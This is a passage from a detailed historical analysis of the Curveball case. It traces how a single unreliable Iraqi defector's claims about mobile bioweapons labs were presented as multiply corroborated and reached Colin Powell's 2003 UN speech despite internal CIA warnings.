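Readers who mistake repetition for confirmation can greatly overestimate the odds that a claim is true. Suppose that one witness's statement doubles those odds. If ten witnesses who have never met all say the same thing, the odds double ten times, rising about a thousandfold. If one witness says it ten times, the odds only roughly double, because someone who lied in the first interview will probably lie in the other nine. Later interviews can still help, since a liar may contradict himself, but only if somebody checks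 them against each other.

Nobody outside the government can tell how many articles in the brief relied on Curveball. The Commission saw only a limited selection, and the White House refused to show any to the Senate Intelligence Committee. The Commission found that the articles it did read had the same faults as the other papers, but worse. They cited multiple sources when the information relied very heavily on one, and some had titles more alarming than their text. They also used information from a known fabricator months after the DIA had issued its notice about him.

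The daily articles had partly taken the place of a full assessment. Before October 2002 the agencies had never produced an estimate devoted to Iraq's weapons of mass destruction. When Senator Richard Lugar said at a hearing on 17 September that the President lacked the benefit of one, Tenet replied, "I see the President every morning, six days a week." Writing a long estimate would have been an occasion to count the sources, but the agencies did not do so when they finally wrote one. The Commission suggested that by then, readers of the daily articles may have taken the estimate's statements of confidence as stronger than its writers intended.

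### The analysts' case

The analysts had grounds for suspicion beyond Iraq's record of lying about its weapons. Satellite images showed activity or rebuilding at a vaccine institute, a castor oil plant and a factory for foot-and-mouth vaccine. Each site had a possible innocent purpose, and Iraq had suffered an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease. The agencies conceded in the estimate that they could not determine whether weapons work had resumed at the foot-and-mouth plant.

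Curveball's story fitted this background well. A WINPAC analyst told the WMD Commission that there was nothing "obviously wrong" with it. Imagery analysts found the sites Curveball had named, with buildings that seemed suitable for the trucks. A CIA analyst told Senate staff that this "looked like more corroboration to us at the time".

The buildings would have been there whether or not anyone kept germ factories in them, and an Iraqi engineer could have known about them for ordinary reasons, so their existence did not confirm Curveball's account. When analysts reviewed the images, they found no sign of the plants. The estimate said that Iraq had "most likely dispersed these units since the source defected". That was possible, but it meant that an empty site could no longer count as evidence against his account.

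A better argument in the analysts' favour is that no agency dissented significantly from the biological section. Even the State Department's intelligence bureau, which had read much the same reports and rejected the main conclusion about nuclear weapons, accepted the claim about mobile plants. The agreement would be stronger evidence if analysts outside the CIA had also known about the doubts over Curveball.

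The analysts were also thinking about the consequences of a mistake. The agencies had badly underestimated Iraq's weapons programmes before the Gulf War, and critics had faulted them for failing to "connect the dots" before the attacks of 11 September 2001. US troops might soon face any weapons Iraq had. Analysts told the WMD Commission that the approaching war had led them to lean towards the worst case.

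An officer deciding whether soldiers need protective suits is right to plan for the worst case. Members of Congress deciding whether to go to war also needed the most likely case, or at least needed to know which one they were reading. In June 2002, CIA counterterrorism analysts warned readers at the front of a paper on Iraq and al-Qaeda that their approach was "purposefully aggressive" in looking for connections, but the October estimate carried no similar warning.

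Most analysts thought that more time would have improved the draft's phrasing but not changed their conclusions, and the Senate Intelligence Committee agreed that the deadline had not caused the fundamental errors. Several analysts still blamed haste. One from the State Department said that the agencies "failed in adequately coordinating the key judgments", and others wished they could have reviewed the draft again.

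Political pressure is harder to rule out, although both inquiries found no evidence that it had changed the analysts' judgments. *Intelligence Failures* (2004), an article from the Carnegie Endowment, a US foreign-policy institute, says the shift between the earlier assessments and the October estimate "suggests, but does not prove" undue influence. The agencies first raised their estimate of the biological threat in December 2000, before George W. Bush took office, so his administration cannot have started the process. But the most definite wording, "we know" and "has", came in the few weeks when the government was seeking support for a war.

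### The public white paper

In October 2002 the CIA also published an unclassified paper on Iraq's weapons, one week before Congress was due to vote on the use of force (Carnegie Endowment, 2004). The work had begun in May, after a White House meeting, as a separate paper for the public. By September the officials in charge thought its summary was weak, so they used most of the estimate's key judgments, after removing what they considered secret or outside the paper's scope.

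The public white paper dropped some of the classified estimate's most important qualifications. In the estimate, the agencies wrote "We judge that all key aspects" of Iraq's biological programme were active, but the white paper's sentence began "All key aspects". The white paper also removed "we judge" from the assessment that Iraq "has some lethal and incapacitating BW agents". It turned a statement about what the agencies could not see into an accusation against Iraq, replacing "We judge that we are seeing only a portion of Iraq's WMD efforts" with "Baghdad hides large portions of Iraq's WMD efforts".

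The officer in charge told Senate staff that he had avoided "we" purely for style. He did not know whether the paper would appear under the intelligence agencies' name or as a US government document, in which case "we" would have referred to nobody. He also thought the heading "key judgments" made clear that everything below it was a judgment.

This explanation has two problems. A government white paper on the same subject in 1998 used "we" only once, yet it expressed doubt with words such as "probably", "apparently" and "the evidence strongly suggests". The 2002 paper also ended up with an identifiable author, since it carried the seal of the Director of Central Intelligence on its cover, according to the National Security Archive (2004), a research group that collects declassified documents. The "we" could have been restored once that was settled.

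The other changes were more than stylistic. The public paper stated that Iraq could deliver biological agents by bombs, missiles, sprayers and secret operatives, "including potentially against the U.S. Homeland". The quoted phrase was not in the matching sentence of the classified estimate. Elsewhere in the estimate, the agencies had written that Iraq would probably attempt attacks on the U.S. homeland if Saddam's government feared for its survival, or possibly for revenge, but the public paper left out these conditions.

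The public paper also omitted a dissent about an Iraqi aircraft. Most agencies thought that Iraq was developing a small unmanned aircraft that was probably meant to spread biological agents. Air Force intelligence, which knew most about such aircraft, thought its main purpose was reconnaissance and had said so in a footnote to the estimate. The public paper gave only the majority view, which it attributed to "most analysts". Council officials said that they did not reveal disagreements between agencies in public documents, because a hostile country could learn which cover stories Americans would believe. That might justify leaving out the Air Force's name or its reasoning, but it does not explain why the public could not learn that the specialists thought the aircraft had a different main purpose.

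The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that by removing the caveats, the agencies had misrepresented their own judgments to the public. This is fair, but the boldest claim in the white paper, "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons," was already in the second sentence of the classified summary, where members of Congress who read it saw the same words. The public could not compare the two summaries until the government released the estimate's key judgments in July 2003, four months after the invasion.

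## The three sources said to confirm him

Three other people reported mobile biological facilities in Iraq, each once, and US analysts counted all three as corroboration of Curveball. Later, one man withdrew his story, the DIA declared another a fabricator, and the CIA discovered that the third had got his information from somebody else.

Their accounts also matched Curveball's less closely than "corroboration" implies. Curveball described production plants that Iraq hid at agricultural sites. An asylum seeker described trailers inside a weapons factory where filled warheads were stored. An Iraqi army defector described mobile research laboratories but did not know what research was done in them. Only the third source, who reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, described something close to Curveball's plants.

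### The asylum seeker who took it back

Defense HUMINT distributed the asylum seeker's report in June 2001. He said Iraq had biological production units on trailers at a special armaments factory, in partly underground buildings behind a fence. According to the Senate Intelligence Committee, he added that workers wore protective gear and that nobody with open sores could go in.

Imagery analysts looked for the trailers at the site and did not find them, but WINPAC's analysts assumed that Iraq was hiding the work from satellites. In February 2003, the Defense Department doctor who had taken Curveball's blood wrote, "We sure didn't give much credence to this report when it came out ..."

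In December 2002 an assistant to the CIA's deputy director nevertheless listed the report among the reasons for believing Curveball. He wrote that the mobile facility was "parked" inside an armaments centre, and a WINPAC analyst changed the word to "housed". Neither version mentioned that the imagery analysts had failed to find the facility.

In October 2003 the man contradicted his earlier account, saying that the factory had no equipment for making biological weapons and that he knew of no production anywhere else. CIA analysts asked Defense HUMINT to find out why he had changed his story. By March 2005, according to the *Case Study*, Defense HUMINT had given them no explanation and had neither recalled nor corrected the original report. The search teams found no mobile plants, so his second account fits the facts better. Nobody has established whether he invented the first account or was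 misreported.

### The defector whose report outlived the warning

Mohammad Harith, an Iraqi major, defected in late 2001 and said that Iraq had disguised biological laboratories as milk and yogurt trucks. Ahmad Chalabi's exile organisation, the Iraqi National Congress, offered him to the US government. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Outsiders, defector helped make case for war* (2004), James Woolsey, a former CIA director who favoured war with Iraq, telephoned Linton Wells, a senior Pentagon official, on 11 February 2002 and told him how to reach Harith. Wells passed this on to the DIA, and two of its officers met Chalabi the same day.

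This route bypassed the CIA, which had distrusted Chalabi's organisation for years. Wells said he had not known of this distrust and had only passed on a tip. Woolsey denied bringing Harith to the Pentagon's attention, but Wells confirmed details of the classified report that the newspaper used for its account.

Unlike Curveball, Harith was available for questioning. The DIA's debriefer met him several times and concluded that some of his information seemed accurate, that much of it "appeared embellished", and that someone had coached him. Defense HUMINT left all of this out of the report it distributed in March 2002. It instead told readers that Harith was "considered reliable" and had passed a lie-detector test.

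The CIA's Directorate of Operations and a foreign service soon judged Harith a fabricator, and Defense HUMINT stopped seeing him after four meetings. In May 2002 the DIA issued a fabrication notice describing his information as unreliable and in some instances "pure fabrication". The DIA now thought he might have passed the lie-detector test because the examiner had not fully explored some subjects.

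A fabrication notice warns readers about a source but does not withdraw his earlier reports. That requires a recall, which Defense HUMINT did not issue. Harith's report therefore stayed in the analysts' databases, still describing him as reliable. The notice was a separate message that Defense HUMINT did not attach electronically to the report, so an analyst who searched for mobile laboratories that summer could find the report without seeing the warning. To avoid using it, the analyst would have had to read the notice in May, remember it, and recognise that the report came from the same man, which is not always obvious from a report's text.

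The agencies also had no electronic record of which finished papers relied on which raw reports, so even someone who spotted the mistake could not easily trace the papers and briefings that had repeated Harith's claims.

Relying on memory did not work even inside Defense HUMINT. A division chief there who knew about the notice cleared Harith's report for declassification before Powell's UN speech without realizing whose it was.

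Forgetfulness is a less convincing explanation for what happened in July 2002. The National Intelligence Council had a paper on the Congress's defectors, dated 10 July, that covered Harith's case. Three days later the CIA cited Harith in a paper for senior policymakers. In October the council's own estimate on Iraq's weapons again included his laboratories.

A recall might not have kept him out of that estimate. The estimate took his claim from a May 2002 Vanity Fair article, which quoted him as an unnamed defector and which Defense HUMINT had no power to recall. The estimate did name him, however, so somebody involved in writing it must have known who the defector was. The WMD Commission thought a recall would probably have kept his claim out of Powell's speech, which officials prepared using the DIA's own report.

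### The man who was not the direct source

The US government has released very little about the man who reported fermentation units on trucks and railway cars, but he seems to have mattered most to the analysts. Tenet cited him as corroboration when he testified to the Senate in September 2002, and a WINPAC analyst did the same when she defended Curveball inside the CIA that December.

The CIA later discovered that he was "not the direct source" of the information about biological weapons that its officers had attributed to him. The published *Case Study* does not identify the direct source. The information could still have counted as independent support if that person had his own access to the programme, but it added nothing if he was repeating Curveball's story or a rumour that Curveball had also heard.

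He may also have failed a lie-detector test. The Senate Intelligence Committee's report contains a heavily censored section on a source who, by elimination, appears to be this man. In a passage left readable, a Defense Department polygraph expert explains that the test can wrongly mark a truthful person as deceptive. The committee would have had little reason to ask about this unless the source had failed one. Harith had passed his, so the tests may have been a poor guide to either man.

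### Warehouses and a drawing

The December 2002 memorandum also listed support that did not depend on other informants: technical intelligence about buildings, Iraqi military documents, and work by US contractors.

In 2000 Curveball told the BND he had worked at an agricultural site east of Baghdad, and the buildings there were real. Someone later identified the site as Djerf al-Naddaf, and Curveball agreed. His agreement was weak evidence because he only had to accept a name someone else had suggested.

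The satellite images also contradicted him. Two foreign services pointed out in 2001 that a wall stood across the path Curveball said the trailers had used. The Iraqis had put it up by May 1997, two months before he supposedly helped assemble a truck there. WINPAC's analysts set this aside because the rest of his story seemed plausible. They knew that the Iraqis had broken down part of the wall and rebuilt it in 1998, and most concluded that the wall was temporary. Some speculated that Iraq had built it to deceive US intelligence. After the invasion, analysts visited the site and found a solid wall six feet high.

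The images were better evidence against Curveball than for him, since anyone who had worked there in July 1997 should have known about the wall.

In *Further Information Regarding US Government Attribution of a Mobile Biological Production Capacity* (2006), Milton Leitenberg, an arms-control expert at the University of Maryland, concluded that the contractors had apparently produced only drawings. He wrote that graphic artists at Battelle, a research contractor, had made them for the CIA. As far as he could tell, nobody had built a mock-up with the equipment shown in the drawings, or produced any biological agent or even a harmless substitute. He did not say how he had learned this. The memorandum's author had called the contractors' work "confirmation/replication of the described design" and added "(it works)", so a reader could easily have imagined a truck with working fermenters in it.

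John McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director at the time, gave a more modest description in 2005, saying that an independent laboratory had assessed Curveball's processes as "workable engineering designs". Leitenberg doubted that any laboratory had been involved.

It is also unclear whose design the drawings showed. The Los Angeles Times reported that artists worked from Curveball's crude sketches. Leitenberg believed they worked from a list, drawn up by CIA staff and the contractor, of the specific equipment such a truck would need. The drawings could not confirm Curveball's design if they showed the CIA's own. If they were based on his sketches, they showed only that his design was plausible, which WINPAC's analysts had already decided in 2000.

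A different contractor, SAIC, began building a mock-up truck in Maryland in September 2001. Leitenberg thought it was almost certainly meant to train special forces who might have to capture such a vehicle, but he could not rule out that CIA officials had also found it reassuring.

### Where the idea may have come from

The handwritten Iraqi notes on "mobile fermentation" at least did not come from Curveball. Leitenberg gave some of the idea's history in a later article for the Federation of American Scientists. An Iraqi general, al-Sa'adi, told UN inspectors in 1996 that he had suggested mobile production before 1990. The senior biological inspectors who heard this did not think such vehicles were likely to exist, and did not give them high priority in 1998 and 1999.

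Scott Ritter, an inspector who specialised in Iraq's methods of concealment, took the possibility more seriously. He met Chalabi in London in January and July 1998, hoping the Congress's informants inside Iraq could help the inspectors. Ritter later said he had told Chalabi he suspected Saddam might have mobile laboratories, which would explain why inspectors could not find them. "We made that up!" he told the New Yorker in 2004, adding that Chalabi had then "fabricated a source for the mobile labs".

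Leitenberg conjectured that the idea of mobile plants passed from Ritter to Chalabi, then to Curveball, and then to the CIA. He also thought it conceivable that the CIA had originally asked Ritter to look into such plants, in which case the idea would have come back to the agency that first raised it. He offered no direct evidence for either suggestion.

The dates fit, since Curveball reached Germany in November 1999, but nobody has shown that he got the story from Chalabi. The CIA's post-war investigators concluded that the Congress had no connection with his reporting. This finding is more credible because the CIA distrusted the Congress, so they had little reason to protect it. A 2006 Senate report was less definite, finding insufficient evidence to determine whether Curveball had ties to the Congress, according to a press account, *C.I.A. Said to Find No Hussein Link to Terror Chief*.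 He may not have needed the Congress's help, since he could have picked up the idea at the engineering centre where he had worked.

A shorter route, from Ritter to Chalabi to Harith, needs less guesswork because the Congress did put Harith forward. Chalabi and his colleagues denied coaching defectors or knowingly supplying unreliable ones. Their Washington representative, Francis Brooke, told the Lawrence Journal-World that the organisation made no claims about the defectors' truthfulness and let US officials decide whether to use them. The DIA's debriefer suspected that Harith had been coached, but that suspicion does not establish who coached him or what he was told to say.

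The official inquiries also disagreed about how much the Congress's sources mattered. The WMD Commission reported that they had a "negligible" effect on the overall assessments, while the Senate report of 2006 found that they had directly influenced the October estimate's judgment about mobile laboratories. Both findings could be true. The agencies relied so heavily on Curveball that they would probably have reached the same judgment without Harith, but his account helped them attribute it to "multiple sensitive sources".

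### How much four sources are worth

When several sources all depend on one person, their agreement is no stronger evidence than that person repeating himself. A simple calculation shows how much more independent sources can add. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of what any analyst believed.

Suppose an analyst starts with even odds that the mobile plants exist. A source then reports them, and the analyst thinks such a report is three times as likely if the plants exist as if they do not. Multiplying the starting odds by this likelihood ratio of three gives new odds of 3:1, or a 75% probability. Each further independent source multiplies the odds again.

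| Evidence | Odds that the plants exist | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source, ratio 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| Four independent sources, ratio 3 each | 81 to 1 | About 99% |
| Four sources who all depend on one, ratio 3 | 3 to 1 | 75% |
| One source, ratio 1.2 | 1.2 to 1 | About 55% |
| Four independent sources, ratio 1.2 each | About 2.1 to 1 | About 67% |

The lower ratio is for a source with a strong reason to lie. If a false story would win asylum almost as often as a true one, an applicant is almost as likely to report plants when none exist as when they do, so the report should change the analyst's mind very little. Even if four such applicants who had never met all reported plants, there would still be a one-in-three chance that the plants did not exist.

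The analysts already expected Iraq to be hiding something, so they did not start at even odds. An analyst who was 80% confident and then heard from a source with a likelihood ratio of 1.2 should have ended at about 83%. The analyst would have had nearly all of that confidence before hearing from the source.

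## The warnings that did not reach the Secretary of State

Between May 2000 and the spring of 2002, CIA officers heard that Curveball wanted asylum, and that the people dealing with him reported that he drank, disappeared and described trucks driving through a wall. His wish for asylum was reason enough to give his account little weight, and the other reports were reason to give it even less. By December 2002 some of the officers were arguing that nobody should rely on him. Colin Powell spent several days at CIA headquarters before his UN speech, trying to remove weak material from it. He later told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had warned him about this argument.

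### Early warnings, 2000 to 2002

The first doubts came from the Defense Department doctor who took Curveball's blood in May 2000. The doctor noticed that Curveball spoke excellent English, was "very emotional, very excitable", smelled of liquor early in the morning and looked ill from a hangover. BND officials denied that Curveball had a drinking problem. The doctor told CIA officials his impressions informally but apparently did not put them in writing for almost three years. WINPAC's analysts knew he thought Curveball might be an alcoholic.

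In early 2001 the CIA's station chief in Berlin reported a complaint from a BND official that Curveball was "out of control" and that the BND could not find him. The WMD Commission accepted in its *Case Study* that the early signs suggested instability more than dishonesty, but thought they should have made the analysts more sceptical.

The wall at Djerf al-Naddaf was a more serious problem because it contradicted the story itself. British intelligence, among others, pointed out that it enclosed most of the main warehouse. Even if Iraq had built the wall to fool satellites, as some analysts supposed, someone would have had to take it down whenever a truck passed.

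UN inspectors saw the wall on 8 February 2003, three days after Powell's speech and nearly six weeks before the invasion. According to the Los Angeles Times, the warehouse had no garage doors, and microbiologist Rocco Casagrande had to crawl in through a metal flap and climb over a huge pile of corn. He tested residue scraped from the floor and walls for bacterial and viral DNA and found no trace of a weapons agent.

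In April 2002 another foreign intelligence service, which the Los Angeles Times identified as Britain's MI6, sent the CIA a mixed assessment of Curveball's reporting. Its officers were "inclined to believe" that a significant part of the reporting was true, because the technical descriptions were so detailed. But they were "not convinced that Curveball is a wholly reliable source". They had found several inconsistencies, and some of his behaviour struck them as typical of people "we would normally assess as fabricators".

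MI6 officially continued to support the reporting, so a reader could find the same message either encouraging or alarming. WINPAC's analysts saw the message and still thought the detail in Curveball's reports and the supposed corroboration outweighed the doubts.

### A lunch in Georgetown

James Pavitt, head of the Directorate of Operations, wanted the CIA to question Curveball directly. His office asked Tyler Drumheller, chief of the European division, to press the Germans for access. In late September or early October 2002, Drumheller had lunch with the BND's Washington representative.

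According to Drumheller, the German representative told him that seeing Curveball would be "a waste of time" because Curveball was "crazy" and had suffered a nervous breakdown. The representative, who had sat in on some of the debriefings, said that the BND was not sure Curveball was telling the truth, and that he himself worried Curveball was "a fabricator". He also warned that the BND would deny all this to avoid embarrassment if asked officially.

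The representative later denied part of Drumheller's account. According to Prados, Tenet wrote in his memoir that the man, when asked several years afterwards, said he had never called Curveball a fabricator and had warned only that Curveball was a single source whose information nobody could verify. This denial counts for little against Drumheller, because one would expect it even if his account were right. But if denials count for little, his account is almost impossible to disprove, so it makes sense to look for other evidence.

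Margaret Henoch, who led the Germany group in Drumheller's division, said she had repeated the German's remarks to colleagues in December 2002. In an email that month, she wrote that the BND had "developed some doubts about him". This makes it very likely that the Germans gave some kind of warning, but the claim that they used the word "fabricator" relies on memory.

Drumheller said he had passed the warning to Pavitt's office, his own staff and WINPAC. McLaughlin, the CIA's deputy director, argued in a statement of 1 April 2005 that this was not enough. He said that if a German officer had given such a warning, someone should have written it up at once as a formal notice and withdrawn some or all of the reporting. "This is how our system is supposed to work," he wrote. He thought doing so might have kept the material out of the October estimate, though the agencies approved that estimate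 on 1 October, possibly before the lunch.

In *Correcting the Record*, a reply to Tenet's memoir, Drumheller wrote that Curveball was the DIA's case and the BND's source. The CIA could not establish that Curveball was a fabricator until it questioned him in March 2004. But Drumheller added that no agency could responsibly use a source's reports while investigating whether he had made them up.

Both men have a point. A private remark from an officer who had promised to deny it was weak grounds for declaring a source a fabricator. But a written warning that the source was in dispute would have needed much less proof, and the Commission does not mention one from that autumn.

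### The meeting of 19 December

By December McLaughlin had realised how much the judgment on mobile plants depended on Curveball, according to his executive assistant. There were also signs that the President or another senior official would soon give a speech on Iraq's weapons. The assistant met Henoch on 18 December, and that afternoon her division asked the Berlin station to try again to get access to Curveball. The assistant called another meeting for the next day to "resolve precisely how we judge Curveball's reporting on mobile BW labs", and hoped to send McLaughlin a short note of the conclusions.

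Four people attended: the assistant, Henoch, a WINPAC analyst who specialised in biological weapons, and an officer from the Directorate of Operations' Counterproliferation Division.

Henoch argued that nobody had properly vetted Curveball and that the CIA should not rely on him. She described what the German had said at lunch and pointed out that the CIA had never managed to question Curveball. His reporting had "improved" remarkably over time, then dwindled once he had permission to stay in Germany.

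The analyst replied that Curveball's information was detailed and technically accurate, and that another source had corroborated it. Henoch said the supposed corroboration showed only that Curveball had been to the site, not that he knew of any biological work there. She also suggested that he could have learned some of it from public sources. The analyst questioned whether Henoch knew the reporting well enough to judge it.

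Both women described the exchange as fairly heated. The Los Angeles Times reported a quarrel that may have happened at this meeting, in which the chief analyst said she had confirmed many of Curveball's details on the internet. "Exactly, it's on the Internet!" the group chief shouted. "That's where he got it too."

Henoch had the better argument, because confirming a public fact does little to distinguish an honest engineer from a liar who looked it up. The analyst presumably knew the reports much better than Henoch did, but that did not help her judge whether Curveball had ever seen a fermenter on a truck.

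The assistant nevertheless deferred to the analyst, whom he called the "master" of the case. He told the Commission that Henoch had clearly said the reporting did not "hold up". He also knew that the BND had described Curveball as an unstable drinker who was hard to manage, but thought it impossible to know whether this was accurate. He was well aware of how much the biological judgment depended on Curveball, and said that without him it had one other human source behind it, "but not much more".

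Henoch said that within a day or so she and Drumheller took their concerns to Pavitt and his deputy, Stephen Kappes. She recalled Pavitt telling her that she was not qualified to judge Curveball and that the analysts should do it. Pavitt did not remember the meeting but said he would have agreed that the decision belonged to the analysts. Defense HUMINT had taken the same position, but it was stranger coming from Pavitt, because he headed the Directorate of Operations, whose officers were responsible for checking sources.

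### Henoch's email and the assistant's summary

Before the meeting, Henoch had emailed her assessment to several officers in the Directorate of Operations, including Kappes. The day after the meeting, the assistant wrote a memorandum titled "Reliability of Human Reporting on Iraqi Mobile BW Capability". The Commission published the opening of the email and long extracts from the memorandum, and the table compares the two.

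| Henoch's email | The assistant's memorandum | Fate of the doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Curveball "had some access to some of this information" | US agencies and several foreign services "judged him credible" after "an exhaustive review" | Lost |
| He was more cooperative "when he needed resettlement assistance" | No mention of what he stood to gain | Lost |
| He was possibly "embellishing, a bit" | "The detailed, technical nature of his reporting" is the first reason for believing him | Replaced by a point in his favour |
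| The BND had "developed some doubts about him" | The service that hosted a 2001 meeting on Curveball, presumably the BND, "may now be downgrading its own evaluation" | Survived, in a later section of questions and answers |
| The CIA had been "unable to vet him operationally" and knew "very little about him" | "Legitimate questions" remained because the BND refused direct access | Survived in part |
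| The agencies had corroborated "portions" of his reporting, mainly that "things are where he said they were" | Technical intelligence, Iraqi documents, the contractors' work and a second émigré all supported him | The limit was lost |

"An exhaustive review" is the hardest phrase to defend, because Henoch had told the assistant the day before that nobody had vetted Curveball properly. The assistant did record that questions remained about Curveball's "veracity", which was more than the agencies had admitted in the October estimate. But a busy reader would first have seen a list of five reasons to believe Curveball, and there was no list of reasons to doubt him.

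The assistant also wrote that one foreign service had recently reaffirmed its favourable view of Curveball, although it would not describe any sources who might back him up. The published text does not name the service. If it was MI6, the assistant had passed on its support but left out its remark about fabricators.

Henoch had already softened the case against Curveball in her email. In the opening, she did not use the words "crazy" or "fabricator", and she said he had had some access. She introduced her assessment with "Although no one asked", which put little pressure on readers to act.

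The assistant sent his draft to the WINPAC analyst, and the Commission found no sign that it went to anyone else, so apparently only one side of the dispute had a chance to check his account of it. The assistant said he would have used the memorandum to brief McLaughlin at their daily staff meeting. McLaughlin remembered that the assistant mentioned some issues with Curveball only in passing, at a time when analysts were assuring McLaughlin that the information looked good.

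Drumheller, however, wrote that emails summarising the December meetings had gone to the aides of both McLaughlin and Tenet. He may have meant messages other than the memorandum, since the Commission saw it and concluded that its author had not circulated it.

### The letter from the BND's president

On 20 December, CIA headquarters received a cable from Berlin with the text of a letter to Tenet from August Hanning, the BND's president. Prados's collection of the public record does not include the letter, so its contents are known mainly from descriptions of it. According to Prados, Hanning wrote that Curveball refused to go public and that the BND would still not let Americans see him. Tenet said in ABC News' *Former CIA Chief Denies Accusations He Misled Powell Before Iraq Invasion* (2007) that Hanning also wrote that he "could not independently verify" Curveball's information. Hanning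 does not call Curveball a liar in either description.

Tenet told ABC News that he never got the letter and did not learn of it until 2006. In his memoir, he wrote that the cable went to Drumheller and that nobody forwarded it to him. He "had simply been told" that the BND had cleared the CIA's use of the material.

Drumheller gave a very different account. He said the BND was answering questions sent at the request of McLaughlin's chief of staff, and that his division had emailed the cable to Tenet's and McLaughlin's aides. When Tenet did not answer, Berlin sent the text again. The original letter came later by diplomatic pouch, and a copy went to Tenet's office in February. Drumheller added that Tenet's office would have received the cable directly anyway, and that McLaughlin's chief of staff had acknowledged it with thanks.

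Common Dreams (2011) reported that the former German foreign minister Joschka Fischer also found Tenet's claims about the case implausible, though Fischer was poorly placed to know what had reached Tenet. The emails Drumheller described could settle whether Tenet's office had the text. Drumheller wrote in his memoir that "a pile of documents two feet high" supported him, but most of the record was still classified when Prados examined it in 2007.

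Tenet's office may have received the cable without Tenet reading it. An aide checking whether the CIA could use the material publicly would have found the answer and might have passed on nothing else. This would fit Tenet's recollection that someone had simply told him the Germans had agreed.

McLaughlin wrote that the permission had indicated, "we thought, that it [the BND] must have confidence in the reporting". Hanning, however, complained to the CIA after Powell's speech, The Local reported. If Tenet had read the letter, he would have learned that the BND could not confirm the story, but not that one of its officers suspected Curveball of inventing it.

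### The last two weeks

On 24 January 2003 the CIA asked Berlin for transcripts of Curveball's interviews by the end of 27 January. The officer who wrote the message said the President planned to use the information in a speech to the UN General Assembly on 29 January. The officer had apparently confused two speeches. George W. Bush gave his State of the Union address on 28 January, and Powell spoke to the Security Council on 5 February.

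The Berlin station did not have the transcripts, but on 27 January it sent the plainest written warning that the Commission published. It reported that the BND had not been able to verify Curveball's reporting and had discussed him with the Americans and others, "but no one has been able to verify this information". The station added that "the source himself is problematical" and that using such information on so important a subject needed "the most serious consideration", but it left the decision to headquarters.

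Shortly afterwards, Drumheller sent McLaughlin's executive assistant an email that Henoch had drafted. The first three points covered Curveball's uncertain whereabouts, his history of being uncooperative, and the BND's terms for publicity. The fourth and most important was that the BND "cannot vouch for the validity of the information". Henoch added that the BND was also concerned that Curveball might not have had direct access to what he described, and that much of what he had reported was not secret.

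On 3 February the assistant wrote back to Drumheller that McLaughlin wanted the station to check on Curveball's "current status/whereabouts". The CIA wished to take "every precaution against unwelcome surprises", which the assistant listed: public statements by Curveball, press reports about his credibility, and reporters getting access to him. The assistant also wanted to know how people in Germany would react in the days after the speech. He mentioned the great effort to vet the intelligence for Powell but did not ask the station whether Curveball's story was true.

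Some operations officers had meanwhile seen drafts of Powell's speech. Henoch said she "couldn't believe" that it relied on Curveball and edited the language to make it more appropriate. Drumheller said he struck out the Curveball material and telephoned McLaughlin's assistant, who remembered neither the call nor a marked-up copy. Another operations officer, who was checking whether the speech would expose secret sources, did recall Drumheller raising the matter and saying that the BND itself thought Curveball was a "flake". This officer did not remember Drumheller making specific deletions, but he emailed a summary of the concerns to another of McLaughlin's aides.

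The doctor who had met Curveball in 2000 also read a draft. The Los Angeles Times' *CIA Was Warned About Defector’s Unreliability* quotes him on his decision to speak up: "I have got to go on record and make my concerns known." On 4 February he emailed his superiors about the hangover, adding that Curveball had got drunk despite knowing about the morning appointment. He asked how thoroughly the BND had vetted Curveball. He thought the problems deserved further inquiry before the CIA made Curveball's information the "backbone" of a major finding.

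His supervisor replied that "this war is going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", and that the "Powers That Be" were probably not very interested in whether Curveball knew what he was talking about. The supervisor later told Senate investigators that he had only been giving his opinion that war looked inevitable. Powell was still revising his speech that night and could have removed the claim, even if war was inevitable.

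### What Drumheller, McLaughlin and Tenet remembered

Drumheller said he met McLaughlin about a week before the speech and told him Curveball could be a fabricator. He remembered McLaughlin replying, "Oh my! I hope that's not true," as if he had never heard of a problem. McLaughlin said he had "absolutely no recall of such a discussion. None." The meeting was not on his calendar, and he said nobody had told him in writing that Curveball might be a fabricator. He said he would never have let Powell use the material if someone had made the doubts clear to him.

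Henoch and Pavitt both remembered Drumheller telling them about the conversation around that time, which is useful support for his account, though what they knew came from him. McLaughlin recalled asking the WINPAC analyst about Curveball in January or February and receiving strong assurances. Something probably prompted him to ask, and Drumheller said the assistant had told him McLaughlin would speak to the analysts.

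The published documents do not contradict McLaughlin's narrower claim about what he had in writing. The email to his assistant contained a serious warning, but the published part does not call Curveball a possible fabricator. McLaughlin may have heard a milder warning than Drumheller remembered, asked the expert, accepted her answer and later forgotten the exchange. Both men would then be honest, but McLaughlin would still be at fault for consulting only the person whose judgment was in dispute.

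McLaughlin also listed occasions on which "no one stepped forward" to object, including the weeks after the speech, when the claim was receiving enormous publicity. This is a fair criticism of officers who said they had been very worried, but it is much less fair for the period before the speech, because McLaughlin's assistant had chaired a meeting at which Henoch objected strongly.

Drumheller's conduct in May 2003 gave Tenet another argument. Before Hanning visited CIA headquarters that month, Drumheller signed a memorandum asking Tenet to thank Hanning for Curveball. Drumheller said he and Tenet had worked this out as a diplomatic ploy to persuade the Germans to let the CIA question Curveball. His explanation is plausible, since the CIA was seeking that access at the time, but the memorandum is not evidence that he had warned anyone.

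Tenet and Drumheller agreed that they spoke by telephone on 4 February, the night before the speech, and that Tenet wanted a contact number for a different foreign service. Drumheller said that the call took place at about midnight, that he reminded Tenet the German reporting had problems, and that Tenet answered "yeah, yeah" and said he was exhausted. Tenet said the call came in the early evening and that Curveball never came up. He described this as his "strong recollection" in a statement quoted in The New York Sun's *CIA Questions Timing of Findings on Faulty Iraq Intelligence*.

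No published document records what Drumheller and Tenet said. Even in Drumheller's version, Tenet heard a passing remark at the end of a call about something else. A tired man could easily have missed its importance, especially if he had never seen Hanning's letter.

The dispute became public as soon as the Commission released its report. According to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Intelligence report sparks CIA feud* (2005), Tenet and McLaughlin "furiously denied" that anyone had told them not to trust Curveball, while the former operations chief and one of his senior officers insisted that there had been heated debates inside the agency. The Commission was confident that McLaughlin had heard doubts "in one way or another", but less sure that he had heard the details. It did not list Tenet among the leaders who had heard the doubts, and it found no evidence that CIA leaders had passed them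 on to Powell.

### Why the criticism lost its force

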